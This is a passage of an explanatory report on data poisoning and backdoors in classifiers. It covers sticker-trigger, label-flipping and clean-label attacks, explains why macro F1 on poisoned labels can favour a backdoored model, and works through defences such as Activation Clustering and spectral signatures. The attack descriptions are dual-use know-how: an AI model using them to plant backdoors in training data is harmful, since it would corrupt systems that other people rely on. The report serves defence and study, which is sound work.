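# Finding poisoned training samples by clustering within each class, and why a classifier's macro F1 cannot guide the search

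## What does it mean to poison a training set, and what does macro F1 measure?

Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting a training set to change what a machine-learning model learns from it. This report is about classifiers, which are models that assign an input, such as a photograph of a road sign, to one class from a fixed list. A developer trains a classifier by giving a learning algorithm many samples, each an input paired with a label that names its class. The algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs mostly match the labels, without checking whether the labels are correct.

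Developers seldom collect all their data themselves. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) lists crowdsourced work, online reviews and customer records among the common data sources. A dishonest contributor to any of these could plant poisoned samples. The poisoned share can be very small. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a demonstration by Carlini and others that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a web-scale dataset, by buying expired domains it still linked to.

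A defender can look for planted samples by clustering the samples within each class and checking whether any cluster doesn't belong there. The defender must choose how to represent the samples and where to set thresholds. Macro F1, the score many developers would use to make these choices, is a poor guide when some labels are false.

### Kinds of corruption

The standard example of poisoning is a stop sign with a sticker on it. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used 8,612 images of US road signs, classed as stop signs, speed limits or warnings. They pasted a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, onto images of stop signs, labelled those images as speed limits and trained a network on the result. The network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed limits. Its average accuracy on ordinary images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained on clean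 data. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the network labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence.

A learned rule like this is a backdoor: the model gives the attacker's chosen output when the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger, which here is the sticker. The source class is the true class of the poisoned samples (stop signs), and the target class is the one they are labeled as (speed limits). The attack success rate is the share of test inputs containing the trigger that the model assigns to the target class, here 90.3%. Gu and colleagues' attacker ran the whole training process. Chen and colleagues used the same example with a weaker attacker, who can supply some of the samples and their labels but cannot alter the training or the finished model. The rest of this report assumes this weaker attacker.

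Wrong labels also arise without an attacker. A tired annotator occasionally labels a stop sign as a speed limit, or a warning sign as a stop sign. This is random label noise, and its errors have no common purpose or pattern. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) remark in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that bad samples in a benign setting tend to degrade a model only slightly.

Label flipping is the malicious counterpart of label noise. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) defines it as altering chosen labels while leaving the data unchanged. For example, an attacker might label ordinary stop signs, without stickers, as "speed limit". Random flips are statistically identical to noise, but flipping only the labels of stop signs photographed at night teaches the model a specific error. According to the commonly used taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards institute,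 an attacker may need to flip labels on a large percentage of the data to ruin a model's overall performance, but flipping works well for changing the prediction on a few chosen samples.

The sticker attack changes both the image and the label. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), another survey, calls this type of backdoor "dirty-label" because anyone who looks at the image can see that the label is wrong.

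A clean-label attack avoids that giveaway by leaving the labels correct. The attacker puts the sticker on speed-limit signs, hoping that the model will associate the sticker with speed limits and then misclassify a stop sign that has one. When Turner and colleagues restricted the sticker-style attack to correctly labelled images, it worked poorly. Even with a quarter of the images poisoned, only one class exceeded 50% attack success. Their explanation is that the model can already classify such images from their ordinary content, without relying on the trigger. The attack worked once they first distorted each image slightly, enough to make it hard to classify but not enough to make the label look wrong. Some clean-label attacks use no trigger and instead alter training images so that the model misclassifies one particular test image.

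The terms "source" and "target" can be confusing in the clean-label case because the poisoned images belong to the target class. Armory's *Poisoning*, the documentation of a software testbed for attacks and defences, uses "source class" only for the class of images that the attacker wants misclassified at test time. In the dirty-label sticker attack, the poisoned images are also taken from this class.

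### What the defender has

The defender has the samples and the labels as given, and can train a model on them. In Han and colleagues' setup, the defender does not know which samples the attacker changed or how many, what label the attacker wants the model to output, or which attack the attacker used.

Defences against poisoning differ mainly in what they assume or require. Some treat every label as true, which suits clean-label attacks, where the input is altered and the label kept, but gives no advantage when the labels are false. Others require trusted data, meaning samples whose inputs and labels the defender has verified. Han and colleagues list methods that need 100 verified images, methods that need 1,000, and one, De-Pois, that by default needs a fifth of the training set, or 10,000 images on the common benchmark CIFAR-10. Verifying that many images is expensive, and people are not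 good at it. Han and colleagues report a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected samples produced by 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the clean-label poisons. In the same study, a single poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones made one detector perform worse than the random baseline.

Activation Clustering, by Chen and colleagues, clusters the samples under each label and is one of a group of methods that need no trusted data. Han and colleagues think these methods tend to discard a lot of clean data to catch the poison. Their own method uses a small, expert-verified set that includes some poisoned examples. But defenders usually have no list of poisoned samples and no budget to compile one.

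For a search within one label, the relevant quantity is contamination, written ε, which is the poisoned share of the samples carrying that label. If 1,000 images carry the label "speed limit" and 150 of them are stop signs with stickers, ε is 0.15, regardless of the size of the rest of the dataset. Published poisoning rates are often percentages of the whole training set instead. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, poisoned 5%, 10% and 20% of 8,000 training images in ten equally common classes and gave every poisoned image the same label. That label had about 800 clean images, so the 5% setting gives an ε of roughly a third, and at 20% the poisoned images outnumber the clean ones (own calculation).

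### Precision, recall and macro F1

An invented test set of 200 road signs illustrates what the usual scores measure. The rows show the true classes, and the columns show the classifier's answers.

| True class | Classified as stop | Classified as speed limit | Classified as warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 95 | 5 | 0 | 100 |
| Speed limit | 3 | 75 | 2 | 80 |
| Warning | 2 | 10 | 8 | 20 |

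Accuracy is the share of all signs that the classifier labels correctly, here 178 of 200, or 0.89. Precision and recall are calculated for one class at a time.

precision = correct classifications into the class / all classifications into the class

recall = correct classifications into the class / all samples truly in the class

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it is closer to the lower one. The classifier answered "warning" 10 times and was right 8 times, so its precision for warnings is 0.80. There were 20 warnings, so recall is 0.40 and F1 is 0.53. The same calculation gives an F1 of 0.95 for stop signs and 0.88 for speed limits.

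Macro F1 is the plain average of these class scores:

macro F1 = (F1 of class 1 + … + F1 of class n) / n

which here is (0.95 + 0.88 + 0.53) / 3, or 0.79. That is ten points below accuracy, and the whole gap comes from a class with only 20 signs in it.

Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two formulas in use under that name. One averages the class F1 scores. The other averages precision and recall separately over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages, which gives 0.81 on the table above. The two results can differ by as much as 0.5 in extreme cases, and the formulas can rank the same pair of classifiers in opposite orders. Opitz and Burst recommend the average of class F1 scores, which is also what *sklearn.metrics.f1_score* in the widely used Python library scikit-learn computes under its "macro" option. "Macro F1" has that meaning in the rest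 of this report.

To tune a classifier, developers train several versions with different features or settings, score each on held-out data and keep the best. Macro F1 is a popular score for this because it gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. Suppose a new setting correctly classifies six of the ten warnings that the classifier had mistaken for speed limits. Accuracy rises by three points, from 0.89 to 0.92, while macro F1 rises by nine, from 0.79 to 0.88. *Are Prompts All You Need?* (2025), a study of software requirements with very uneven classes, chose macro F1 because the majority class can dominate an average weighted by class size. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) describes macro F1 as the metric of choice in many tasks.

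These reasons are sound when the labels are correct. But macro F1 compares predictions with the labels in the held-out data, so false labels there distort the score too.

Even with a clean test set, macro F1 falls under some kinds of poisoning and barely changes under others. Khan and Abusaqer tested two kinds on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. They first gave random wrong labels to a randomly chosen 20% of the training images, which is in effect label noise. The macro F1 of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, fell from 0.899 to 0.827, while that of random forests, which combine many decision trees, fell only from 0.947 to 0.939. They then planted a backdoor at the same 20% rate, with a small white square as the trigger. Logistic regression's macro F1 was 0.896, almost the same as its clean value, but the attack success rate was 98.8%. NIST makes the same distinction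 more generally. It says that monitoring standard metrics such as F1 usually reveals attacks that degrade a model on all samples, whereas backdoors cause harm on a small set of inputs.

In Gu and colleagues' road-sign experiment, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the target class, fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, but accuracy on warning signs rose, and the published average dropped by only 0.7 percentage points. Weighting the three classes equally, as macro F1 does, would have made the drop 1.7 points (own calculation). A developer with no clean model for comparison would probably not have noticed either drop.

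### Detection F1

Papers on poisoning also report F1 for a different task, which is detecting the poisoned samples. A defence that marks each training sample as poisoned or clean is a two-class classifier, and the F1 for its "poisoned" class is called the detection F1. In the earlier example, 150 of the 1,000 samples labelled "speed limit" are poisoned. If a filter marks 160 samples as poisoned and is right about 140 of them, its precision is 140/160, its recall is 140/150 and its detection F1 is 0.90. Detection F1 does not measure how well any model classifies road signs. Accuracy is a weak substitute for detection F1, because a filter that marks nothing would be right on 85% of these samples.

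Computing detection F1 requires knowing which samples are poisoned. Researchers know this because they planted the poison themselves, but a defender in the field doesn't, and so can't use detection F1 to tune a detector. The F1 of 100% that Chen and colleagues report on road signs is a detection F1, while the 0.896 that Khan and Abusaqer report is the classifier's macro F1. Armory lists the filter's F1 separately from the trained model's accuracy.

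### Features, k-means and the silhouette

To group samples, we need to measure the distance between them, so we represent each sample by a list of numbers, called its features. A person can choose what the features measure, such as the proportion of red pixels in an image or how often each word occurs in a review. Features can also come from a neural network, which passes an input through a series of layers that each output a list of numbers called activations. Chen and colleagues use the activations of the last hidden layer, the one just before the output layer. Either way, each sample becomes a point in space, and samples with similar features lie close together.

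k-means is a clustering algorithm that splits points into k groups so as to make the total squared distance from the points to their group centres as small as it can. The user picks k. The algorithm starts from k provisional centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until nothing changes.

Suppose five samples have one feature each, with values 1, 2, 3, 8 and 10, and the algorithm starts with k = 2 and centres at 1 and 2. In the first round, the point at 1 forms one group and the other four points form the second, whose centre moves to 5.75. In the second round, the points at 2 and 3 are nearer to the centre at 1, so they join that group. The groups are now {1, 2, 3} and {8, 10}, with centres at 2 and 9, and a further round changes nothing. On harder data, some starting centres can lead to a split that is not the best one, so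 in practice people run the algorithm several times.

The silhouette measures how well a point fits the group it has landed in. Let a be its average distance to the other points in its own group, and b its average distance to the points of the nearest other group. Then

silhouette = (b - a) / max(a, b)

For the point at 3, the distances to the other points in its group are 2 and 1, so a = 1.5. The distances to 8 and 10 are 5 and 7, so b = 6. The silhouette is (6 - 1.5) / 6 = 0.75. If the algorithm had grouped the point at 3 with 8 and 10 instead, a and b would swap values and the silhouette would be -0.75. Silhouette values range from -1 to 1, and the score of a whole clustering is the average over its points, here 0.77.

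k-means with k = 2 returns two groups whether or not the data contain two, as Chen and colleagues point out, and a positive silhouette score does not settle the matter. The evenly spaced points 1, 2, 3 and 4 have no natural division, yet the algorithm splits them down the middle and the split scores 0.47.

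## Why does macro F1 mislead when it is used for tuning on poisoned labels?

A defender usually takes the held-out data for tuning from the same collection as the training data, so an attacker's false labels end up in both. Macro F1 then rises when a classifier repeats the false labels. Verifying the held-out labels fixes this, but an ordinary verified test set contains no triggers, so a backdoor barely changes the score. Also, no version of F1 measures how the samples within a class are positioned relative to each other, which is the information a clustering search uses.

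### Higher scores for learning the false labels

Suppose a held-out set has 1,000 speed-limit signs (class A), 1,000 stop signs (class B) and 1,000 warning signs (class C). An attacker has put stickers on 100 of the stop signs and relabelled them as speed limits, and done the same in the training data. In the held-out set, label A now appears on 1,100 samples and label B on 900.

Suppose a developer compares two settings. With one, the classifier learns the attacker's rule and classifies every stop sign with a sticker as "speed limit". With the other, it ignores stickers and classifies every sign correctly. F1 for a class is twice the number of samples correctly classified into it, divided by the number classified into it plus the number labelled with it. Measured against the given labels, the correct classifier gets 2 × 1,000 / (1,000 + 1,100) = 0.952 for class A and 2 × 900 / (1,000 + 900)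 = 0.947 for class B.

| Classifier | F1 for A | F1 for B | F1 for C | Macro F1 on labels as given | Macro F1 on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned the false labels | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.967 |
| Classifies every sign correctly | 0.952 | 0.947 | 1.000 | 0.967 | 1.000 |

The three class scores are for the labels as given. A developer who tunes on those labels will pick the backdoored classifier. On the true labels, each classifier gets the other's macro F1 score, because F1 is the same when predictions and labels are swapped.

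When the classes are equally large, the gap between the two classifiers is very close to the share of false labels in the whole set, here 100 in 3,000 (own calculation). With ten classes of 1,000 samples and only 50 flips, the gap shrinks to 0.005, which variation between training runs can easily hide. In *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) trained networks three times each on CIFAR-10 with 20% to 60% of the labels corrupted. With ordinary training, the standard deviation of final accuracy between runs was 0.2 to 2.3 percentage points, depending on the noise. A half-point gap will therefore often not determine which setting is chosen, and whether that setting learns the backdoor is then mostly luck.

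This depends on the false labels having a pattern. A classifier can reproduce them on held-out signs only if something in the image, such as a sticker, distinguishes the mislabeled signs. If the attacker had picked the 100 stop signs at random, a setting could score 1.000 only by chance.

### Test sets without the trigger

A clean test set with correct labels removes that reward, but a backdoored classifier still scores well on it, as the earlier experiments on road signs and handwritten digits showed. A study of malware detection found the same across a range of amounts of poisoned data.

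Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, used software designed to modify malicious Windows programs so that they still work but a detector classifies them as harmless. They then simulated adding such programs, some of them mislabelled, to the training data of a new detector. They varied the share of modified programs in the training data in nine steps from 0.1% to 20%, and the fraction of those programs labelled harmless in eleven steps from none to all, which gave 99 classifiers for each of two datasets. They scored each classifier by its F1 on an unmodified test set and by its evasion rate, the share of held-out modified malware that it classified as harmless.

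On the first dataset, the classifier trained without any modified programs had an F1 of 0.9960 and an evasion rate of 26.1%. When mislabelled modified programs made up 0.5% of the training data, the evasion rate rose to 92.8%, but F1 was still 0.9960. When the same proportion of modified programs was added with correct labels, F1 was 0.9965. Correctly labelled modified programs generally lowered the evasion rate. A developer comparing the hardened and compromised detectors by F1 would have seen a difference of only 0.0005. Across all 99 classifiers, F1 never fell below 0.989.

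These numbers are limited evidence because they are F1 for a two-class problem, not macro F1, and the poison was a population of disguised programs with no single trigger. The first dataset was also easy. Košťál and Jureček attribute the near-perfect scores on it to its many similar samples, and the baseline classifier trained on it reached an F1 of only 0.43 on the second dataset. In the experiment on the second, more varied dataset, F1 started at 0.987 and changed more at the highest doses. As with the stickers, though, the test set contained no modified malware, so F1 could not reflect how the classifier handled it.

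A backdoored classifier's macro F1 would drop only if the test set included stop signs with stickers and *correct* labels. Held-out data from the poisoned collection has the stickers but with the attacker's labels, and a clean test set has no stickers. A defender who could collect correctly labeled signs with stickers would already know the trigger.

### Identical scores for different feature spaces

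Macro F1 depends only on the confusion matrix, the table of how many samples of each class the classifier assigned to each class. *Multiclass Learning from Noisy Labels for Non-decomposable Performance Measures* (Zhang and Agarwal, 2024) defines a large family of scores this way. Two sets of features that lead to the same predictions therefore have the same macro F1.

In a made-up example, six signs are labeled "speed limit". Four are speed limit signs, and two are stop signs with stickers. The classifier predicts "speed limit" whenever a single feature is above 5.

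- With one choice of feature, the genuine signs have the values 10, 11, 12 and 13 and the stickered ones 20 and 21. k-means with k = 2 puts the two stickered signs in a group of their own, with a silhouette score of 0.84.
- With another choice, the genuine signs have the same values but the stickered ones lie at 11.5 and 12.5. k-means now separates 10, 11 and 11.5 from 12, 12.5 and 13. Each group contains one stickered sign, so the clustering has achieved nothing.

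The classifier gives the same answer for all six signs in both cases, and its macro F1 does not change. Anyone who picks features by macro F1 assumes that better classification brings better detection, but nothing in the score's definition supports that.

In the extreme case, a feature could copy the label as given. Macro F1 on those labels would be 1.000, but every sample of a class would sit on the same point, so no clustering algorithm could separate the poisoned samples from the clean ones. A search that maximises F1 on the given labels would not penalise such a feature.

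### The case for tuning on noisy labels

However, Chen, Ye and colleagues (a different group from the one behind Activation Clustering) proved that accuracy on noisy labels can be a sound guide to accuracy on true labels. Their proof requires that the chance of a wrong label depend only on the sample's true class (class-conditional noise), and that the correct label remain the most likely one for each class. It also assumes that a perfect classifier is among the candidates.

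Suppose each stop sign has a 10% chance of being relabelled as a speed limit, whatever the picture looks like. A classifier that predicts "stop" for every stop sign will match about 90% of their labels, and one that always predicts "speed limit" will match about 10%. If a classifier predicts "stop" for some and "speed limit" for others, its expected agreement is a weighted average of these two rates, which cannot exceed 90%. The same holds for every class, so the classifier that is always right has the highest expected accuracy on the noisy labels. That accuracy equals one minus the overall share of false labels.

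Chen, Ye and colleagues also bound the true error rate of a nearly optimal classifier. It is at most the classifier's shortfall from the best possible accuracy on the noisy labels, divided by the smallest margin between the chance of the correct label and the chance of any wrong one. In the example, stop signs have the smallest margin, 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8, so a classifier one percentage point below the maximum noisy accuracy is wrong on at most 1.25% of signs (own calculation).

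In practice a developer has a finite sample of noisy labels. Chen, Ye and colleagues calculate that, with 1,000 such labels, there is a 99% probability that a given classifier's measured accuracy overstates its accuracy on the full noisy distribution by no more than 0.048. This bound applies to one classifier chosen in advance. For the best of 50 settings, dividing the 1% risk among them in the same formula gives a bound of 0.065 (own calculation). Both bounds are larger than the 0.033 gap in the road-sign example, but they describe the worst case, and typical errors are smaller.

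In their experiments, they gave 40% of CIFAR-10's training images random wrong labels, set aside 5,000 of the noisy images, and kept the version of the network that scored highest on those. Its accuracy on clean test images was 90.1%, against 74.2% for the network at the end of training. On Clothing1M, a collection of a million clothing photographs with real annotation errors, selecting the network on noisy labels gave 69.1% accuracy and selecting it on verified labels gave 69.0%. When label errors are accidental, a developer may lose very little by validating on noisy data.

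An attacker who uses a trigger breaks the condition that errors depend only on the class. In the road-sign example, 3.3% of all labels and 10% of stop-sign labels are wrong, but every stop sign with a sticker is mislabeled, so a classifier can predict the wrong labels from the picture. A backdoored classifier that answers "speed limit" for stickered stop signs agrees with the given label every time and reaches an accuracy of 1.000 on the noisy labels. Estimating the flip rate of each class wouldn't expose the problem, because the rate for stop signs is 10% whether the attacker chose which ones to mislabel at random or by their stickers.

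Learning can tolerate label flips that depend on the input to some extent. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) gives a guarantee for two classes when the flip rate varies from input to input. It bounds the loss in AUC, which is the chance that a classifier's numerical output is higher for a random positive sample than for a random negative one. The bound includes the factor 1 / (1 - 2ρ), where ρ is the highest flip rate for any input. The factor is 1.25 when ρ is 10% and 10 when ρ is 45%, and at 50% there is no bound. An attacker can push ρ to 100% with very few samples, so the guarantee can fail even when the average flip rate is low.

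### Does the guarantee cover F1?

The theorem by Chen, Ye and colleagues is about accuracy. For F1 the answer is mostly no, even without an attacker.

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, asked which scores a developer can optimise on corrupted labels without knowing how much corruption there is. They worked with two classes and a general model in which each label's samples are a mixture of the two true classes. One score that passes is the balanced error, the plain average of the two classes' error rates. If ε₁ and ε₂ are the contamination of the two labels, then

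balanced error on given labels = (1 - ε₁ - ε₂) × balanced error on true labels + (ε₁ + ε₂) / 2

If ε₁ + ε₂ < 1, multiplying by one constant and adding another does not change the order of any two classifiers. AUC also preserves this order, and Menon and colleagues present evidence that these are "essentially the only measures" that do. F1 does not, and choosing its best cut-off generally requires knowing the corruption rates.

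Accuracy also fails the test of Menon and colleagues. This result is consistent with the 2020 theorem because they do not assume that a perfect classifier exists, and they allow the corruption to change the class proportions freely. When both classes have the same flip rate, they find that accuracy is safe too.

Macro F1 can mislead even under the 2020 theorem's stronger assumptions, as an invented test set shows (own calculation). The set has 1,000 stop signs and 20 warning signs. Annotators have mislabelled 300 of the stop signs as warnings, at random, so 320 signs carry the label "warning" and 700 the label "stop". This noise meets both of the theorem's conditions. One classifier classifies every sign correctly. The other recognises all the warning signs but also classifies 300 stop signs as warnings. Its errors are unrelated to the labelling errors, so about 90 of those 300 have the label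 "warning".

| Classifier | Accuracy on noisy labels | F1 for warning | F1 for stop | Macro F1 on noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.706 | 0.118 | 0.824 | 0.471 |
| Calls 300 stop signs warnings | 0.588 | 0.344 | 0.700 | 0.522 |

Macro F1 ranks the perfect classifier second, although accuracy ranks it first. The false labels have inflated the rare class to sixteen times its real size, and that class counts for half of macro F1. Such a reversal requires heavy flipping from a common class into a rare one. If the annotators had mislabelled only 100 stop signs, and the second classifier had called only 100 stop signs warnings, the perfect classifier would have had the higher macro F1, 0.617 to 0.575. Still, developers are most likely to choose macro F1 over accuracy when classes are very uneven.

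When the errors do depend only on the class, a developer who knows the flip rates can correct the score. Zhang and Agarwal show that the confusion matrix on noisy labels is the true one multiplied by a matrix of these rates, so the developer can undo the multiplication and compute the score from the result. Their guarantees cover micro F1, which pools the counts of all classes, and several averages of class recall. Macro F1 is not among their examples, but it is also a function of the confusion matrix, so the same step can correct it for a given classifier. In the example above, the corrected macro F1 is 1.000 for the perfect classifier and 0.471 for the other.

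For the stickered signs, the correction gives an impossible result. With the correct flip rates, it returns a confusion matrix for the backdoored classifier in which −100 speed-limit signs are classified as stop signs (own calculation). The negative count would at least alert a developer who had learned the rates from an independent source, but developers would usually have to estimate them from the same poisoned labels.

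The theory for F1 is less developed than the theory for balanced error and AUC. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026), which estimates the best values those two scores could reach on a task, handles simple label corruption but leaves F1 for future work. It also excludes corruption that depends on the input in arbitrary ways. The formula from Menon and colleagues holds only if the mislabelled stop signs are typical stop signs, which an attacker's are not, so switching from macro F1 to balanced error would help against random errors but not against a trigger.

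### Selecting models on noisy labels in practice

Rankings have reversed in experiments without an attacker. In *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021) trained two image classifiers on CIFAR10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with about 51 human annotations each. They corrupted 40% of the labels in both the training and the validation data, and the chance that a label was flipped depended on the image. One classifier had first learned from images without labels, and the other used co-teaching, in which two networks select likely clean samples for each other.

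| Classifier | Accuracy on noisy validation labels | Accuracy on clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained without labels | 46.5% | 65.8% |
| Co-teaching | 45.9% | 69.9% |

A developer with only the noisy labels would have deployed the worse model. This is one pair of models from 2021, and the 0.6-point difference on noisy labels could be chance. But the better model's real advantage of 4.1 points did not show up at all on those labels, which is harder to dismiss.

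More recent evidence is more favorable to noisy validation. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) compared ten methods for learning from noisy labels, plus ordinary training, on seven medical datasets. Networks tend to learn useful patterns early and fit the wrong labels later, so it matters a lot when training stops. For each method, they reported accuracy on clean test data at three points: when it was highest, when accuracy on noisy validation data peaked, and in the last few rounds of training.

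On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images in nine classes, ordinary training with half the labels randomly wrong reached 93.8% at its best checkpoint. The checkpoint selected using noisy validation labels scored 93.0%, while the last rounds averaged 52.3%. Across all the methods, with 20% or 50% of the labels wrong, the selected checkpoint was usually within about five points of the best. The largest gaps, about ten points, occurred when half the labels were wrong and the errors depended on the image.

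At 90% noise the selection stopped being useful, and in about half the cases the last rounds did better. This roughly matches the theorem. By Ma and colleagues' formula for random noise, each wrong label then has a probability of 0.1125 and the correct label only 0.10 (own calculation), so the correct label is no longer the most likely one.

These results support using noisy validation to decide when to stop training on data with ordinary mistakes. They don't carry over to poisoning, because both studies measured the chosen models' accuracy on ordinary images, and neither included an attacker who planted errors with a common pattern.

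### What a small trusted set repairs

When the held-out samples have verified labels, a model no longer scores higher for learning false labels. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, studied this approach for regularisation, a penalty on large parameter values that keeps a model from following individual training samples too closely. In their setup, the model learns its parameters from the poisoned training data, while the developer chooses the penalty strength that minimises the model's error on a small trusted set.

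Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested logistic regression and deep networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images. The attacker knew everything about the system and aimed to raise the overall error. A fixed regularisation penalty lowered accuracy in the absence of an attack if it was too strong, and left the model easy to damage if it was too weak. Tuning the penalty on the trusted set gave both accuracy and robustness, and the tuned penalty grew stronger as the attacker added more poison. Earlier work had held the penalty constant, which they argue made regularised models look more fragile than they are.

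The study did not test backdoors. Backdoors barely raise the error on trusted samples without triggers, so they would give this kind of tuning little signal.

If the defender gets the trusted samples by drawing 100 at random from the poisoned road signs and checking them by hand, about three will be stop signs with stickers and the label "speed limit". The defender will then have found the attack without needing a score. But if only 50 of 10,000 samples are poisoned, there is a 61% chance that a check of 100 will find none of them (own calculation). Scores from such a small set are also imprecise for tuning. For a classifier that is right 90% of the time, accuracy measured on 100 samples has a standard error of three percentage points.

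Choosing which samples to label more carefully might reduce the number of labels needed. *All models are wrong, some are useful* (Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that starts with a set of trained classifiers and a pool of unlabelled samples. It repeatedly selects for labelling the sample expected to give the most information about which classifier is best. In tests with more than 1,500 classifiers on 16 datasets, it needed up to 94% fewer labels than the strongest competing method to find the best classifier.

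Okanovic and colleagues did not consider poisoning, but their method might help with it. If one candidate has learned a backdoor and another has not, and they otherwise behave alike, they disagree mainly on samples with the trigger, so the method would tend to send those samples to a human. This is untested, and it would work only if the pool contained triggered samples and at least one candidate had not learned the backdoor.

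Even with trusted labels, macro F1 does not measure how samples are arranged inside a class. In the example with six signs, macro F1 is the same for both features no matter how carefully someone has verified the labels.

Macro F1 on trusted data is still worth computing because it can reveal attacks that damage performance across all classes, as well as mistakes by the defender. A filter that removes suspicious samples can easily remove most of a small, unusual class by mistake. If, after such filtering, the classifier never answered "warning" on the earlier test set of 200 signs and called those ten signs speed limits instead, accuracy would fall only from 0.89 to 0.86, but macro F1 would fall from 0.79 to 0.60 (own calculation).

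## Why would poisoned samples form a separate group inside a class?

A network with a backdoor can classify an ordinary speed-limit sign as "speed limit" because of its shape and number, and a stop sign as "speed limit" because of a sticker on it. The activations in earlier layers may still reflect which cue the network responded to, so features taken from those layers can differ between clean and poisoned samples with the same label. Chen and colleagues built Activation Clustering on this idea.

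### Where the difference comes from

Chen and colleagues also suggest why this difference should exceed the ordinary variation within a class. Training rewards a network for telling stop signs from speed-limit signs, and a network with a successful backdoor still does so when there is no sticker. A stop sign with a sticker still looks mostly like a stop sign, so its activations should lie fairly close to those of other stop signs. Training does not reward the network for telling one speed-limit sign from another, so the clean samples should stay closer together.

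Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) emphasize the trigger more in *Demon in the Variant*. They trained backdoored networks on traffic signs, then pasted the trigger onto random images that belonged to no class. The networks assigned at least 98.7% of these images to the target class. When Tang and colleagues plotted the features along the two directions in which they varied most, poisoned images from two different source classes overlapped but lay apart from the clean images of the target class.

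The two accounts lead to different predictions when the attacker uses several source classes. If the original content dominates the features, stop signs and warning signs with the sticker should form two groups, and if the sticker dominates, they should form one. Both effects could occur in the same network. Chen and colleagues plotted a class of digits that had been poisoned with samples from three source classes. The poisoned samples sat together and also close to clean samples of those source classes.

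Neither account guarantees a gap, because training also pushes all samples with the same label towards the same output. The gap vanishes in the extreme case described earlier, where a feature copies the label. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) nevertheless expect a gap for backdoors. A trigger is strong evidence for the label, so the network should amplify it, and the amplified signal separates the poisoned samples from the rest. They found the signal too weak to detect in raw pixels because images of the same class vary so much. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) gives a similar explanation, in which poisoned samples become more aligned with one another as the model learns to associate the trigger with the label.

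### A class as a mixture of two groups

Tran and colleagues describe a poisoned class as a mixture of two populations, where a share ε of the samples is poisoned and the remaining 1 - ε is clean. The gap between the two groups, Δ, is the mean feature vector of the poisoned samples minus that of the clean samples, and |Δ| is its length.

Each group also has some spread around its own mean, which a covariance matrix describes. The matrix contains the variance of every feature and a measure of how each pair of features varies together, and it determines the variance along any direction. For simplicity, suppose that both groups have the same covariance matrix Σ. Tang and colleagues make a related assumption. They treat an image's features as a part that identifies the class plus a variation, such as lighting or pose, whose distribution is the same for all classes.

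The mean of the whole class lies between the two group means, closer to the larger group. The clean centre is εΔ away from it on one side, and the poisoned centre is (1 - ε)Δ away on the other. These offsets add to the covariance of the class. Weighting each by the size of its group gives

(1 - ε) × ε²ΔΔᵀ + ε × (1 - ε)²ΔΔᵀ = ε(1 - ε)ΔΔᵀ

and therefore

total covariance = Σ + ε(1 - ε)ΔΔᵀ

Here ΔΔᵀ is the matrix of all products of two entries of Δ. It adds variance in every direction except those at right angles to the gap, where the poisoned class is exactly as spread out as a clean one. The variance along the gap rises by ε(1 - ε)|Δ|².

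In the earlier class of 1,000 samples with 150 poisoned ones, ε(1 - ε) is 0.1275. A gap of five standard deviations would raise the variance along the gap from 1 to 1 + 0.1275 × 25 = 4.19 (own calculation).

We can check this with the six signs from the previous section, where the genuine signs are at 10, 11, 12 and 13 and the stickered ones are at 20 and 21. The two groups have slightly different spreads, so Σ is the weighted average of their variances, 0.92. Their centres, 11.5 and 20.5, are nine apart, so the gap contributes 1/3 × 2/3 × 81 = 18. The sum, 18.92, is the variance of the six values.

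Tran and colleagues' measurements show the same pattern in a real network. They added poisoned pictures of cars to the cat class of CIFAR-10 and recorded the three largest singular values, which measure the spread along the three most variable directions. These rose from 1,017, 892 and 878 to 1,884, 1,031 and 914. The new second and third values are close to the old first and second, as we would expect if the poison added a single direction of large variance.

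### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues use the extra variance to find the poisoned samples. They call the trace these samples leave in the covariance a spectral signature. Their method has five steps.

1. Train a network on the untrusted data and record the features of all samples with a given label.
2. Subtract the mean of these features from each sample, so that the class is centred on zero.
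3. Find the direction v along which the centred samples vary most.
4. Project each sample onto v and square the result. This is the sample's outlier score.
5. Remove the samples with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest.

The spectral signature method trains one network on all the classes, then records features, scores samples and removes the highest scorers separately for each label, because the defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose. It then trains a new network once on the remaining samples from all classes. The defender must also set an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples, and the method removes 1.5 times that number from each class. With a limit of 500 on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, it discards 7,500 images, at least 7,000 of them clean (own calculation). *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the same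 procedure to models trained on program code.

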